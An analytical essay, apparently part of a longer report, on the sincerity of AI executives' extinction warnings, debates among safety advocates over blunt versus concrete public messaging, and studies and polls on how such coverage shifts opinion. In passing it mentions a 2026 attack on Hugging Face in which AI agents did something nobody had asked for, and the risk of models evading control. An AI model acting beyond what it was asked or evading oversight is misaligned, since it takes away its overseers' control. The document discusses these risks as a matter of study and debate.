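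Kokotajlo's case is stronger. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it, and departing staff who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. He refused, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the policy, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his willingness to lose them is still good evidence of belief.

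Alexander estimates that Coxon's unvested shares were probably worth millions of dollars, though after such a short time in the job he was giving up future pay more than savings. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment, and later estimated about a 50% chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

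All four have gained attention from their warnings, and Kokotajlo now runs an organisation that safety donors fund. But none of them could have known how large their audience would be, and some people who left in similar circumstances got very little attention.

Employees who speak out but keep their jobs risk less than those who resign. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after saying that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Common Dreams reported. He added that the risk from present models was low, so he wasn't telling customers to avoid the product. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatories. A junior engineer ran little risk by signing, because the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement also asks only for tools to make a slowdown possible. The number of signatures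 shows that worry about losing control is common inside the companies, but not how much any signatory would sacrifice for it.

### Whether a plot would be foolish

Alexander's third reason is the weakest evidence of sincerity, because clever people sometimes adopt foolish plans. Whether the plan is foolish also depends on what the warning asks for. A company seriously risks its business when it tells senators that its product might kill them and asks to be regulated. Signing the one-sentence statement of 2023 carried almost no risk, so a cynical executive could sensibly have signed it.

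Alexander's argument also counts only against the claim that executives planned the warnings as a strategy. If they merely noticed that their story was working and kept telling it, as Kayser-Bril suggests, then there was no plan for Alexander to call foolish. His argument applies best to the autumn of 2026, when talk of bans gave an executive who was warning only for profit a strong reason to stop.

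### Leaders who warn and keep building

The best evidence against the leaders' sincerity is that they keep building what they say might kill everyone. Some safety advocates, like the cynics, conclude that the leaders are insincere. One reader commenting on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that OpenAI and DeepMind "aren't actually taking" existential risk seriously and should count as the real danger.

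The leaders reply that they are caught in a race. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September, Axios quoted Pachocki, the chief scientist of one of the two leading companies, as saying that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

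Executives in a race would keep building whether they were frightened or indifferent, so observers can infer little from the building alone. What each company did when it could have acted on its own is more useful evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. No rival forced OpenAI to break that promise, although computing power was scarce and a lot of money was at stake.

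Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence of sincerity. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI captured the market with ChatGPT that November. That decision was expensive and is hard to explain if the company's fear was only for show. In February 2026, however, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan argued that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to be bound while competitors pressed on. He may be right, but the promise would have mattered most in that situation.

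### Altman's changing tone

If a speaker's alarm follows the evidence about AI, it should generally have risen since 2015, as AI grew more capable, but Altman's has both risen and fallen.

| Date | What Altman said or did | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Head of the start-up investor Y Combinator |
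| January 2023 | Said the worst case was "lights out for all of us" | About to announce a multibillion-dollar investment by Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Asked the Senate for licensing and signed the extinction statement | Head of the leading AI company, with ChatGPT six months old |
| June 2025 | Wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", mostly in praise of what would follow | Had told senators a month earlier that compulsory approval of models would be "disastrous" |
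| April 2026 | Called Anthropic's warning about Mythos "incredible marketing" | Losing ground to Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Endorsed pacing | Under public pressure after Coxon's resignation |

Altman was already choosing his words carefully in 2023. At the May hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about humanity's existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that he hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but still didn't mention extinction. The hearing gave him an excellent chance to use the threat of extinction to sell his product or to frighten senators into protecting it, and he didn't take it.

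Altman's softer tone in 2025 is harder to defend. AI was improving quickly, and nobody had worked out how to control a superintelligence, which *The Gentle Singularity* itself lists as unfinished work. He may have softened his tone because the new administration in Washington disliked talk of AI risk. He may also have been reassured that hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. His public statements fit both explanations, so the strength of his warnings is a poor measure of how worried he is.

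### Shared assumptions and the pull of a group

People can sincerely believe something mainly because those around them do. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) look for the unstated assumptions behind writing on existential risk. They searched two academic journal databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers mainly about the subject. They report finding many bold claims with little support. Authors often treat intelligence as a contest between humans and machines, as in the Turing test, and some suppose that AI will become conscious. One author expects it to develop motives once it grasps its "own mortality". Few discuss the companies and infrastructure that any such AI would depend on.

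The review fairly criticises those papers, but they may not be the ones that persuaded Hinton or Amodei. Much of the influential work on AI risk appeared in books, blogs and conference papers, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, and a search of journals leaves most of it out. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a conscious machine. The review is also unreliable on politics. It says that Marc Andreessen helped move extinction risk to the centre of American policy, but he has spent millions of dollars opposing the people who warn about it.

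Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described the group pressure from inside in "The AI Timelines Scam", a July 2019 essay about forecasts that AI would match human abilities within about 20 years. She argued that such forecasts bring in money and make the forecaster's work seem urgent, and pointed to earlier projects, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computers of the 1980s, that had raised large sums on promises they didn't keep. She was especially suspicious of an organisation that said its reasons for expecting AI soon were secret because revealing them would speed AI up, a claim nobody can check. Taylor called her evidence suggestive but not proof.

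Events since 2019 have supported the short forecasts more than Taylor's suspicion of them. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023. But Taylor's account of the incentives doesn't depend on whether the forecasts fail, because someone who makes a correct prediction because they benefit from making it is still a bad guide to the next question.

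*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. Safety advocates conclude that learning about the danger makes people take it seriously. Another possible explanation is that people who find the subject silly don't read about it, while those who do read about it meet others who are afraid. An experiment could distinguish the two by randomly assigning AI researchers to study the arguments for a few weeks and measuring their opinions before and after.

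A second pressure discourages people from criticizing the companies. In the forum post *Akash's Shortform*, a safety advocate observes that many newcomers hope to work for a leading laboratory and fear that strong criticism would end their chances. Someone subject to both pressures would find it comfortable to believe that AI is terribly dangerous and that the better laboratories deserve support. Many safety advocates now hold this view, which is close to Anthropic's position. They may have reached it through good reasoning, but the incentives would have led them to the same view.

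### A sincere fear and a convenient conclusion

An AI executive who warns of extinction usually believes both that AI could destroy humanity and that his own company should help build it. The old documents are good evidence that the first belief is sincere. The second came later or with the business plan, and it is the one that makes him money. In his May 2015 email, Altman expresses the fear in one sentence and soon afterward gives the reason to start a laboratory.

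Motivated belief is most likely in the argument that careful people should build AI because others will anyway. The argument may be sound, but accepting it allows a frightened person to do whatever an ambitious one would have done, which is a strong reason not to examine it closely. Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with a similar thought, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, though he called it "the normal excuse".

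Defenders of AI safety sometimes argue for the value of the research rather than the sincerity of the researchers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), for example, say in a footnote in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the field can't be much of a scheme to collect money, because humanity would benefit from the research even if safety turned out to be easy and the researchers all lost their jobs. That benefit is a reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence of why people do it.

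The evidence also differs too much between speakers to support a single verdict. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. Amodei has a record going back to 2013, a costly delay in 2022 and a broken promise in 2026. Altman has an early warning, a private email to a potential backer and a public tone that has changed with his circumstances. Brockman is on record mostly as wanting to win. Neither Altman's adjustments to his message nor Kokotajlo's courage is evidence about the other man's sincerity.

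The same tests apply to people who aren't afraid of AI. Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, the only winner of the 2018 Turing Award who dismisses the danger, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The hint of a financial motive is unfair by Alexander's own standard, because LeCun was making light of the risk more than a decade before he had that company, much as Amodei was discussing it before he had his. However, LeCun was already working for Facebook when he helped Zuckerberg try to calm Musk down.

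## How safety advocates argue over what to say in public

Some safety advocates accuse their allies of deliberately making public warnings too mild, rather than too alarming as their opponents claim. Other advocates reply that most people stop listening at the word "extinction", so a campaign should start with harms people already worry about. The two groups of advocates largely agree about the danger but disagree about how much of what they believe to say in public.

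### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

The harshest attack came in October 2023 from Leahy and Gabe, in an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". Connor Leahy then headed Conjecture, a London AI company, and his co-author signed with a first name only. They said they kept meeting people who reasoned like this:

1. It would be best if companies stopped trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can.
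2. A stop isn't politically possible, so I'll campaign for something that is.
3. If I admit that I want a stop, people will take me less seriously on the smaller measure.
4. So I'll keep quiet about it, without saying anything false.

Leahy and Gabe call the fourth step lying, because the silence predictably leaves other people with a false belief. The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum was that this isn't what "lying" means, and the traditional definition supports that objection. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, the writer called such feedback disappointing. But silence can mislead people without being a lie, so the choice of word matters little.

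The essay's example dates from 2023, when several advocates were praising "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises stricter safety measures as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe say many of these advocates privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop. When the two called for a stop, they heard that hardly anyone in AI safety agreed with them.

Leahy and Gabe's practical argument is about coordination. Suppose ten policy advisers privately favour a stop, and each would say so once two others had. Nobody speaks, so anyone who asks around wrongly concludes that no serious person wants a stop. If two of them go first, the other eight follow. Advisers often say they can't step outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable. Leahy and Gabe answer that what advisers say in public sets that range.

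Two of the replies raise more serious problems. The forum commenter pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. In the LessWrong discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, another reader doubted that the accused held the belief they were said to be hiding, since many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If that is right, Leahy and Gabe mistook disagreement for cowardice. Their evidence is mostly private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

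Others have described the same gap between what people believe and what they say in public. MIRI, the institute where Amodei debated strategy in 2013, wrote in May 2024 that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version" in public. On *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a forum thread by the founder of PauseAI's American branch, a technical researcher commented that policy professionals are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause. Coxon's posts, which Zeteo reproduced, made a similar claim about executives. Everyone making these claims wants other people to be blunter, so they may be too ready to believe that most people privately agree with them.

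### MIRI's case for bluntness

MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote its 2024 communications strategy. She favoured candour mainly because she thought a politician might support a reporting rule as part of a bargain, but nobody would shut down an industry without understanding that it might kill their own children. She also thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that plenty of other groups were already being diplomatic.

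MIRI's public message is candid, but it is also a strategic narrative. Duleba says that MIRI chose its tone because "we think it has the best chance of real success". She planned which audiences to reach and how, including through a short popular book that would leave the complications to an online reference. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, an essay on honesty, makes the general point that people who say only true things still choose which ones, and tend to choose those that make them look good. MIRI's defence is that the claim it puts first in public is also the one it believes matters most.

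In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that timid requests make people suspicious, because anyone who thought everyone was going to die would ask for more than annual reports. He had advised friends drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz described AI regulation as a gift to China and that J. D. Vance described it as protection for established firms. Soares took this to mean that politicians hadn't understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction.

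If he is right, advocates who water down their message invite accusations of regulatory capture, because listeners who hear a small request and a vague reason will look for a hidden motive. But he makes the bill sound weaker than it was, since it would also have let the state sue developers. He also admits that he and his friend each took the veto as support for what they already thought, so it can't show which of them was right.

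Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most of the people they reached through distant personal connections also endorsed it. Famous strangers seldom answered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so publicly.

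Five out of seven is impressive and shows that blunt talk doesn't automatically repel security officials. But Soares can't say how the same people would have received a milder book, and the politicians MIRI most wants to persuade kept their praise private. He also describes urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest remark was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a bigger worry and could start within three years. The story illustrates misplaced caution well, though one official may not be typical.

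### The case for jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the most detailed case for choosing a different message. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Of the other two, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously but think most people can't engage with it because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

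They acknowledge that this psychology comes from research on other subjects. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although nobody had lived through such a war. They answer that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, a serious AI incident could make people more willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

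The paper's main evidence is a message test, a way to measure which wordings or themes move an audience. On 20 and 21 October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using quotas and weighting to make the sample resemble the population. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In all, respondents answered almost 16,000 questions, and each message appeared about 3,500 times.

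| Theme | Result | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Warnings of risk did better than appeals to consensus |
| Children | High | All three messages did similarly well |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | One message about an AI therapist did very badly |
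| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The abstract's claim that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, since the youngest adults ranked it above two other themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk even though they also concern mass death, so an aversion to thinking about death can't be the whole reason that existential risk came last. People may find it easier to picture a weapon than a machine that escapes control. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the score of the weapons messages.

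### What best-worst scaling can measure

The technique is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose someone sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as the best and D as the worst. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, because A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. The technique also makes people choose between messages. On an ordinary five-point scale, a generous person could give all 18 messages a four, and a campaigner wouldn't learn which ones that person preferred.

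The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people chose it as best 1,225 times and as worst 525 times, its score would be:

(1,225 − 525) / 3,500 = 0.20

A message with those two counts reversed would score −0.20. Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the scores across the whole set average about zero, however stirring or dull the messages are.

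The scores therefore rank the messages against each other without showing how well any of them works. In one hypothetical country, the jobs message might get 300 of every 1,000 readers to sign a petition, and the extinction message 280. In another, the figures might be 30 and zero. If people judged their own reactions correctly, the jobs message would score higher in both countries. But a campaigner who cared most about extinction would lose few signatures by talking about it in the first country, while doing so in the second would waste money.

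The test also doesn't show that any message changed anyone's mind or behaviour, because the team didn't compare opinions before and after or check whether anyone later signed or wrote anything. Participants predicted what would move them, and such predictions can be wrong. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Jobs, the winning theme, might therefore worry many people but lead few to write to Congress. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur who favours concrete messages, cites a British trial in which extinction again came last but jobs did only moderately well.

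Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. Without the message about the therapist, mental health would have scored about zero instead of clearly negative. A better sentence about extinction might have made a similar difference.

Some advocates have read too much into the ranking. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, says that existential risk comes last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, and cites Seismic. If this refers to the message test, it mistakes how well a message persuades people for how much they worry about the risk. A person can be very worried about extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition in response to a message about their children.

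### A campaign about children and chatbots

Suppose a group that exists to prevent human extinction runs advertisements about teenagers who came to harm after becoming attached to chatbots. It chose the subject because messages about children do well in tests. Whether the campaign is honest depends on what the group believes about the harm, what it tells people about its wider aim, and what it asks politicians to do.

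A group can honestly campaign about a harm that isn't its greatest fear, just as someone who opposes coal mainly because of climate change can honestly campaign about soot if they believe it damages lungs. The group would mislead people if its leaders thought the chatbot cases were extremely rare but presented them as typical. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to excusing this. They explain that vivid cases make people overestimate how common a harm is, then say such stories help raise AI's political importance "regardless of how common they may be".

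Disclosure is a matter of degree. The group could state its main aim on every leaflet, on its website, or only in a strategy paper that no parent will read. A leaflet can't say everything, but a parent who asks whether chatbots are the group's main concern should get a straight answer. Setting up a separate organisation with a name like "Parents for Safer Chatbots" and hiding who runs it would be much worse.

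John Sherman, who runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that his "primary concern is x-risk" (existential risk), but that advocates have to take "side roads" to reach it, by appealing to people who worry about their children or about data centres. By saying this on the record, he was more open than many campaigners would be, but someone who sees only an advertisement may never read the interview.

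The comparison with the minimum wage is less helpful here. A campaigner who settles for $15 wants more of what their supporters already want. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots hasn't agreed to any part of a campaign against superintelligence, so the group behind the petition has more to disclose.

The measures should also suit the harm. A ban on romantic chatbots for minors would, but a limit on the computing power used to train the largest models wouldn't, because a small model can also harm a lonely teenager. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend measures between these two, including safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These could protect children if the tests cover how a model talks to them, and the same inspectors could later look for signs that a model evades control. Trippenbach and colleagues call this effect "spillover" and say it isn't guaranteed.

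They also worry that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age restrictions on chatbots, which many parents would consider a success. Suppose Congress offered to ban companion chatbots for minors and do nothing else. If the group supported the bill, it would be an ordinary coalition partner that had hoped for more. If it tried to block the bill to hold out for audits of the most advanced models, it would be using parents' support to oppose a measure many of them want.

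### Reach against trust

Messages about concrete harms can attract people who reject the argument about extinction. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replied that they wouldn't join a movement focused only on extinction, because they thought the arguments were wrong and would help AI companies market themselves. The reader said they would join one that addressed harms people can already see.

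The post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of teenager Molly Russell drew attention to how Instagram's algorithm promoted harmful content. Parliament eventually passed a much broader law on online platforms, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The example shows that a narrow cause can lead to an adaptable law, but extending rules from social media to chatbots is a far smaller step than extending them to an AI that resists human control.

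The post also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes a minute and attending a march can take a day, so the comparison is weak evidence about which message is stronger. The entrepreneur also mentions a success for the other side. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures. A frank message may work better on a legislator in a private meeting than on someone glancing at an advertisement, so both camps could be right about their own audiences.

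Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he fears that a popular movement would eventually drop existential risk in favour of demands that attract more supporters, such as a halt to data centres. He also worries that a badly run movement would damage experts' current credibility. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the people who organise will decide what the law contains.

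Blunt warnings also carry risks. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. PauseAI, whose public chat server he had used, condemned the attack. A single case can't show how much the warnings contributed, and millions of people have heard them without becoming violent. But a message that a few companies may kill everyone will reach some people whom no campaigner would want to reach. Sherman left the Center for AI Safety just over two weeks after it hired him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

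Selective campaigns are more open to the accusation of managing a story, because a critic may find evidence for it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for example, Trippenbach and colleagues write that the idea of a chatbot leading a child to suicide "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They call the real deaths tragic and are open about their aims, but a hostile reader could easily quote that phrase alone to make them sound like publicists.

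Candour doesn't prevent the accusation either. Coxon said plainly that AI might kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, conceded that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but still called his resignation part of an orchestrated campaign of media manipulation. Candour does help if someone investigates. A reporter who obtained a blunt group's private messages would find much the same opinions it expresses in public, while a selective group would have to explain why its private priorities differed from its public ones.

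### After September 2026

No large campaign group seems to have announced a new communications strategy since Coxon's resignation, but some had already changed course. In 2024 MIRI said it wasn't investing in protests, though some of its staff attended them as individuals. In March 2026 Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco, a month after he and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders. They moved closer to popular politics but kept their message about extinction.

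Alexander noted in October that the AI companies had changed more visibly, by calling for a slower pace. Hall (2026) interviewed security experts for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. The experts preferred to argue from incidents already on record, which they thought justified tighter oversight but not panic.

That approach could suit both camps of advocates. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of recent, concrete example that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, and it involved AI agents doing something nobody had asked for, which is close to what MIRI fears. The Seismic test took place nine months before the attack, so none of its 18 messages could mention it. Repeating the test with a message about the attack would show whether people still rank loss of control so low now that there is a real example.

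## How coverage of extinction risk affects public opinion

Safety advocates who test their wording and opponents who accuse them of spreading panic both assume that warnings change public opinion, but a warning can change one part of public opinion about AI without changing the others.

A hypothetical nurse reads about Coxon's resignation and learns that some engineers expect AI to kill everyone (awareness). She thinks there is perhaps one chance in ten that they are right (perceived probability). When a pollster asks what will decide her vote, she names rent and hospital staffing, so AI has little salience for her. She would still support a law requiring companies to test their models. A journalist could accurately describe her as worried about extinction, as uninterested in AI as a political issue, or as a supporter of regulation.

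Many pollsters ask how "concerned" people are, which mixes how likely they think the danger is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the odds at 1% can reasonably say she is very concerned. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans separately how worried they were about AI and how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and 50 years.

Public awareness of extinction risk from AI was low when the warnings of 2023 began. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to draw attention to such risks, measured it at 7% early that year and 12% by the middle. Awareness, perceived probability, salience and policy support must be measured separately, but studies of coverage seldom include more than two of them.

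### Agenda-setting and partisan cues

According to agenda-setting theory, news influences which issues people think are important more than it influences their opinions on those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 presidential campaign by interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The voters' ranking of the issues closely matched how much coverage each issue got.

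A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which caused the other, because editors also cover what their readers already care about. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar and colleagues avoided this problem by editing television news bulletins and showing them to volunteers over several days. Viewers whose bulletins included extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to rank defence as a more important problem.

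If the theory applies to AI, a burst of stories about extinction should quickly make AI seem more important, and the effect should fade when coverage drops. This could happen without readers changing their minds about how likely extinction is.

When an issue is complicated, people often adopt the position of politicians they trust. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party he said supported it, and paid little attention to how generous its benefits were. Voters can follow partisan cues only once politicians have taken sides, and the American parties had not clearly done so on AI before 2026.

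### What the press prints

In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT* (2023), Roe and Perkins classified 671 headlines about ChatGPT and AI that British news outlets ran between January and May 2023. Warnings of impending danger were the most common theme, but these did not necessarily mention extinction. The sample also ended in the month when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction risk.

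In a later count covering 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only about 7% of articles on AI's harms. The two results are compatible, because most frightening stories about AI concern something other than extinction. The headline study may be the better guide to what people absorb, since many people read only the headline. Both samples end before September 2026. Johnston describes "weeks of serious coverage" after Coxon's resignation, but he counted posts on X, not newspaper articles.

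Journalists can also exaggerate the public's fear when they report on it. In mid-September 2026, several outlets covered what seems to have been the same poll about whether AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams called this fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026), who attributes the poll to Politico, went further with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A person who rates a risk as moderate need not be afraid of it, let alone terrified. Readers who see the last headline could become more worried simply because most other people seem to be.

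### A book talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how a much longer warning affected an audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising several objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

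The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The table groups these changes by how much people said they had already heard about the subject, and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

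| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, which makes sense because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But the 60% represents only nine people, and the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates represents two. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate one of Kestin's objections, that models trained on human writing might be easier to align, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

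The averages are also approximate, because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. If someone's estimate rose from 59% to 61%, it would therefore count as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The study had no control group that answered the questions before and after a talk on an unrelated topic, so we can't know how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Participants had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and some may have wanted to be agreeable. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were the least impressed, leaving them out made the talk look more persuasive. The speaker, Soares, also co-wrote the study and runs an organisation that wants the public to accept his argument. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social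 pressure.

This was also an unusually receptive audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. An hour of argument and discussion moved this self-selected audience by an average of six points, and a headline glimpsed while scrolling on a phone probably has less effect.

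### Articles, videos and tone

In a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group saw a news article or a video about AI extinction risk. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

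Georgiadis also asked people before and afterwards to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. On average, 40% of a group either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher the second time, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on what they had seen. She counted these people as more aware of the risk. But this measure leaves out people who ranked AI lower or stopped mentioning it, so random changes can look like greater awareness. If half of all people changed their rankings slightly when asked twice, and half of those happened to move AI up, a quarter would be counted as more aware even if they had read nothing.

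This study also had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the 40% was shuffling. A commenter on the forum summary pointed out that the online panel from which participants were recruited leans liberal and well educated. Georgiadis didn't check how long the effect lasted, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that read an article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One version of the article focused on the dangers, another stressed promising work to prevent them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

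The frightening article raised readers' ratings of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely to choose 1. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could have been due to chance.

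The article that most increased readers' sense of danger did not clearly do the most to increase support for regulation. Johanna found that readers were more likely to support an agency if they thought regulation would work and found the article believable, and they found the frightening article less believable. Campaigners might therefore choose a different article depending on whether they want people to worry or to back a law.

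She used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the texts, such as a better example, could explain part of the result. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. The basic effect is better supported, because Hoes and Gilardi's larger randomised experiments also found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe.

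These studies measured opinions within minutes of exposure and didn't ask where AI ranked among other issues. They are reasonable evidence that a warning briefly raises perceived risk. Polling is the only evidence on longer-term effects and on AI's ranking among other issues.

### Polls since 2023

A change between two polls is informative only if the pollsters asked the same question. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

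| Date | People surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov (2023) survey run less than two weeks after the letter calling for a pause, and the second from YouGov's repeat of the survey that November. The third is less certain because MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives it without naming the pollster, though the wording appears to be the same.

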